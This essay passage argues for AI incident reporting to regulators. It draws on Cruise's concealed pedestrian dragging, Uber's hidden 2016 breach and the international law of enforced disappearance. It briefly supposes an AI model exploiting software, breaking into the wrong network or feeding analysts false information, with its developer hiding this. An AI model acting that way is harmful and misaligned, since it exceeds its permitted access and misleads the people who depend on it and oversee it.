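| DMV | A video whose content is in dispute | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
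| Reporters | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | 24 October, in a company blog post |

The omission came out because the agencies talked to each other. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which a DMV spokeswoman identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the collision. Nothing like this was possible in 1942, when the German state controlled every office that an inquiry about a prisoner passed through.

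Officials could have learned of the dragging sooner. The police could have impounded the car and its data on the night of the accident, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a 14-second clip that did not show the dragging. NHTSA had the full video from the first day, but its *Consent Order* records that Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October did not mention the dragging. A regulator still has to examine the evidence it holds, and it would normally use the written report to decide where to look.

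Cruise and the DMV disagree about what Cruise showed at the meeting on 3 October. The DMV recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, although a forensic search was inconclusive. When Cruise employees showed the DMV a six-camera video on 13 October, an official reportedly asked where the nine-camera view was, which is consistent with the DMV having seen the full video. But the report of that remark comes from Cruise's own employees, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. The phone call to the utilities commission is similarly disputed, and the commission's analyst swore that Cruise had not offered to share any footage.

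Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident. "We are under siege," one wrote that night. Ten months after the law firm reported, however, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, not the meetings, so the admission and the law firm's finding can both be true. Still, a company's admission against its own interest deserves more weight than a favourable finding by lawyers it was paying.

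The case also shows the risk of relying on staff to speak up. Some employees worried at the time that the DMV and NHTSA had not understood what happened, but Quinn Emanuel found that nobody acted on this concern. Two senior employees seem to have been relieved that the DMV had not noticed.

Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The utilities commission added $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. These penalties total $2,112,500, well below the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, as it took its driverless cars off the road in every city, recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24 per cent of its staff in December. State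 regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist also reports, so the most detailed public account of the affair is one that Cruise commissioned.

Most AI developers would face less pressure than Cruise did. The accident happened on a city street, in front of witnesses, and left a woman injured. Several agencies had a reason to ask about it, and one could take the company's cars off the road.

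### The Uber breach

Uber hid a data breach that hardly anyone outside the company knew about. In October 2016 hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how companies protect consumers' data, was already investigating Uber over a very similar 2014 breach.

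The Ninth Circuit's appeal judgment, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), gives the facts in the case of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which presented the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan helped to draft the agreement. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the general counsel. He also approved new statements assuring the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some was unencrypted.

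The FTC had nearly every advantage the Red Cross lacked, including legal authority, an open investigation and recent testimony from Sullivan on this subject. It still did not learn of the second breach for more than a year, because it did not know to ask about one. The people whose licence numbers the hackers took could not complain, since nobody had told them.

The secret came out after Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of an earlier settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with additional reporting duties.

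In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a data breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The US Supreme Court declined to review the conviction, as MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reports.

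Sullivan's conviction depended on circumstances that may be missing when an AI developer stays silent. To convict him of obstruction, the jury had to find that a federal proceeding was under way and that he knew about it. He argued that he had no personal duty to disclose the breach. The judges did not need to decide this, because neither side disputed that Uber had such a duty, and the judges had no reasonable doubt that the jury had found Sullivan responsible for Uber's failure to disclose. To convict him of misprision, the jury had to find that the hackers had committed a felony.

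If an executive conceals a break-in by the company's own model, there may be no investigation to obstruct and no clear duty to report. A model cannot commit a felony, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company had committed one. Besides bringing in reports, reporting laws therefore create a legal duty, so that people can be punished for staying silent.

Cruise hid part of a publicly known accident for weeks, while Uber hid an entire event for more than a year. This is what we would expect if hiding a whole event protects a company better, though two cases cannot prove it. The secrecy also failed in both cases. If a hundred companies had concealed something similar and ninety-eight had succeeded, the public would still know of only two. The penalties therefore show what can happen to a company that is caught, without showing how often officials catch one.

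### When a company has good reasons to keep quiet

German officials told inquirers that the proceedings did not allow further information, but this served only to keep the prisoner's fate secret. A company, by contrast, may withhold incident data to protect someone.

Chatbot logs contain what people have typed about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so a developer is right not to publish them. A regulator can usually work from counts, dates and a description of what the model did, with the names removed. If someone has died, it may need the whole conversation, and the family or a court can authorise disclosure. The Fourth Geneva Convention similarly lets a government keep harmful details from inquirers but not from the central tracing agency.

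Protecting a victim's privacy can also suit the company. According to people at a meeting in the early hours of 3 October, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted reporters to see only four seconds of video, to avoid showing the woman's injuries. The clip would also have shown that another driver hit her first. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Vogt knew about the dragging by then, so he may have been trying to spare her. But a company that cites a victim's privacy can ask the victim what she wants disclosed, and an injured person will often want regulators to know everything.

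Security flaws justify a delay in telling the public how a model exploited a piece of software, but not in telling the regulator or the software's maker. Since hackers can break into regulators' systems too, the developer might send a plain summary first and the technical details later by a safer route.

Trade secrets justify leaving details out of the public version of an incident report, since they might show a rival how a developer trains or tests its models. When Cruise published an engineering consultant's analysis of the collision, it blacked out confidential business information. Regulators in many industries receive such material under rules that forbid them to share it.

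Legal privilege is the only one of these reasons that normally lets a firm withhold information from a regulator too. It keeps confidential what a client tells its lawyers when seeking legal advice. Without it, an executive worried about an incident might avoid asking a lawyer at all. But privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so emailing a server log to the legal department does not make the log privileged.

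A company's investigation of itself is harder to classify, because lawyers often run it and claim privilege over the result. Quinn Emanuel's report is labelled "Privileged and Confidential", but Cruise published it anyway. Cruise also gave prosecutors some other privileged documents under a limited waiver, which the US Department of Justice cited as one reason it agreed to defer the prosecution. A government can therefore encourage a company to share its findings without abolishing the privilege.

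Each of these reasons may justify withholding some details. None of them justifies hiding from a regulator that a serious incident took place.

### Why the law of disappearance concerns states

A company that concealed everything its model had done to someone would not be committing an enforced disappearance. The 2006 convention covers only people who have been arrested, abducted or otherwise deprived of liberty. Its main definition also requires the perpetrators to be state agents or people acting with the state's authorisation, support or acquiescence.

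The legal scholar Giorgou defends this link in *Enforced disappearance*. She calls the offence a typical "crime of state" and argues that lawmakers created it to emphasise states' responsibility. She says that extending it to private groups would shift some of the stigma from governments to those groups and add little, because ordinary criminal law already covers most similar acts.

The family of an ordinary kidnapping victim can go to the police, but in an enforced disappearance, the state that took the person or let others take him also controls the prisons, the records and the officers who would search for him. In *Harmonizing Legal Approaches to Enforced Disappearances*, Reyes, Farbstein and colleagues describe the state as both perpetrator and gatekeeper, which leaves victims with far less information than the state has. An AI developer does not control the police, but it can still control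 access to the evidence.

Mexico shows why some lawyers want a broader rule. More than 110,000 people have disappeared there since the 1960s, over 98 per cent of them from 2006 onwards. Drug cartels acted alone in some cases and with corrupt officials in others, and relatives often cannot tell which.

The UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances' *Statement on non-State actors* (May 2023) explains that a state is answerable for disappearances that private groups carry out with its authorisation, support or acquiescence. Authorisation means permission, spoken or written. Support includes information, money, weapons, training and infrastructure, even if the state did not provide them for the purpose of making anyone disappear. Acquiescence, the broadest of the three, covers a state that knew or ought to have known about disappearances, or about a real and imminent risk of them, and tolerated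 them, deliberately failed to act or created the conditions for them. If there is a known pattern of disappearances and the state has not taken the necessary measures to prevent, investigate and prosecute them, it must prove that it did not acquiesce. These rules can apply to private security companies as well as to paramilitaries and organised criminals.

If a private group acts without any such link to a state, the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances generally regards the act as kidnapping or abduction. It makes exceptions for armed conflicts within a country and for groups that control territory or perform government-like functions. A private group can also commit enforced disappearance as a crime against humanity if the act is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

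Reyes and colleagues welcome the broad reading of acquiescence and the shift in the burden of proof, but object that the statement leaves a hierarchy of victims, because people taken by a group with no link to the state have less access to remedies such as reparations. Giorgou, writing ten years before the statement, also thought acquiescence was the best way to deal with private groups. But she pointed out that it does not help where a government is willing but too weak to stop them.

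None of these rules was written for companies that withhold computer logs, but acquiescence is still useful as a comparison because it concerns the government's role. Officials who know of a pattern of serious AI incidents and never ask for the records share the blame for what stays hidden.

### When the state shares the secret

Most of the differences between a company and a state shrink or disappear when the company works for an army or an intelligence agency. Suppose soldiers use a developer's model to decide whom to arrest, and it picks the wrong man. The officials who could subpoena the logs belong to the same government as the soldiers and may not want anyone to read the logs. As the customer, the army has little reason to punish the developer for staying silent. An engineer who tells a newspaper may be committing a crime by revealing classified information. The prisoner may never learn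 that a model was involved, and if he sues in an American court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out.

If the soldiers then concealed where he was, the state would be responsible for an enforced disappearance. The company's position would be less clear, because the UN committee's rules on support concern help that a state gives to a private group, and here the company would be helping the state. A prosecutor would have to argue that people at the company were accomplices, whom Article 6 of the convention also covers, and would need evidence of what they knew.

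Most incidents in classified work would probably not involve a prisoner, so the convention would be irrelevant to them. A model might, for example, break into the wrong network or give analysts false information. The government would have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit the weakness. But as with security flaws, that reason justifies keeping the details from the public, not from an inspector, judge or legislator with a security clearance.

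Such a monitor would be independent of the developer but perhaps not of the customer. Emil Michael, whom the White House chose to design its incident-reporting system, is a defence official whose department also buys AI systems. It would be safer to send reports about military systems to a body that does not use those systems, and to let its inspectors take records directly from the company's servers. Otherwise the inspectors would know only what the army and its contractor chose to send, much as the courts that tried NN prisoners depended on the police.
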